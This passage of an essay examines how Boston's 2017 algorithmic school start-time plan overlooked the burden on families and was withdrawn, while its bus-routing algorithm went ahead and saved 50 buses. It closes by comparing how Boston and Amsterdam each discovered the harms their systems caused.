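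The youngest pupils would have fared less well. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) reports that 10% of white, 31% of black and 27% of Latino primary pupils then started before 8 a.m. Under the plan, just under half of every group would have started that early. The equity penalty cannot prevent this levelling down, because it is zero whenever two groups are equally badly off. The parents' group QUEST asked in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* whether a plan that distributes hardship equitably is a good plan.

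### The burden of changing

In December 2017 the district published new start times for 105 of its 125 schools (WBUR, 2017). Some primary schools were to move from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents described small children waiting for buses at 6:30, afternoon care they could not afford, and siblings on three different schedules. WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that one school with many medically fragile pupils was to open much earlier, although the district had promised to give such schools priority. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. On 22 December the superintendent withdrew the plan, writing in a letter that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (Dorchester Reporter, *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*).

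The model could have taken disruption into account. Bertsimas and colleagues list "limiting change from the current bell times" among the available objectives, and it requires only a penalty for each bell time that differs from the school's existing one. *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, in The Regulatory Review, recounts that the district considered this goal but dropped it in favour of others. The district underestimated the effect of leaving it out.

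The omission also affected equity. A fair plan could spread early starts equally, spread disruption equally, or give each family a time that suits its needs, and these aims can lead to different schedules. The district measured how equally early starts were spread. Its equity statement accepted that change might be especially hard for families on low incomes, and the civil-rights organisation NAACP opposed the plan for that reason. A parent with fixed shifts may have no way to collect a child two hours earlier. The district had surveyed families about their preferred times, but fewer people responded at schools with many disadvantaged pupils, and the district could not tell from the survey whether richer and poorer families wanted different times for their younger children.

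Different burdens would have needed different additions to the model. Ito's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* suggests constraints on extreme cases, such as schools that would have finished at 1:30 p.m., which the district could have imposed by deleting those times from the permitted list. For families with children at two schools, it could have added a penalty for awkward pairs of times, in proportion to the number of families affected. A limit on how far any school's times could move in one year would have spread out the disruption, but it would also have preserved some of the old inequality for longer, because the existing times favoured richer families.

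### Fifty fewer buses

The bus-routing part of the project went ahead. Staff had planned routes by hand, school by school. The new algorithm prepares several sets of routes for each school, because a set that looks wasteful for one school can save a bus elsewhere. It then picks the combination that lets buses move most easily from one school to the next.

The algorithm's routes could serve everyone with 530 buses instead of 650. They also met firm limits, including a maximum ride of an hour and suitable buses for pupils in wheelchairs. The district cautiously removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved about $5 million, and the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. In 2019 the district was still using the algorithm each summer to draw up the main schedule, which staff then adjusted by hand during the year, according to Route Fifty (2019).

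The new routes left families' working days mostly intact, which probably explains much of why they were received differently from the new start times. The start times would have saved more, up to $15 million a year according to The Regulatory Review.

### How each city found out

Amsterdam had defined a specific harm, measured it in several groups and tested the software on a limited number of people before adopting it. But it had not capped the number of investigations or checked how the software treated parents. The pilot's figures showed that investigations had risen and that the gaps between groups had reversed. Outside auditors found the problem for parents because they asked for results that the city had never calculated. Boston had a model that could represent almost any goal, and clear measures of cost, health and racial balance. But it had not measured how the change would affect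 each household, and families pointed out those effects within days of seeing their own school's new time.

Protests are useful for revealing a burden that nobody has counted, but they are a poor guide to how many people bear it. Almost everyone in a photograph of the Boston protesters was white, while only about 15% of the district's pupils were white, and families who liked their new school times had little reason to attend. Boston had consulted about 10,000 people beforehand, mostly about abstract goals. If it had also shown a sample of families from every income group their provisional times, it could have found the same burdens earlier and better estimated how common they were.

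Cancelling the plans also left existing problems in place. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and it repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Boston's high school students kept their early starts. According to the City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement* (2025), almost all of the city's schools began at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 by 2025, which lets most buses make three runs each morning.
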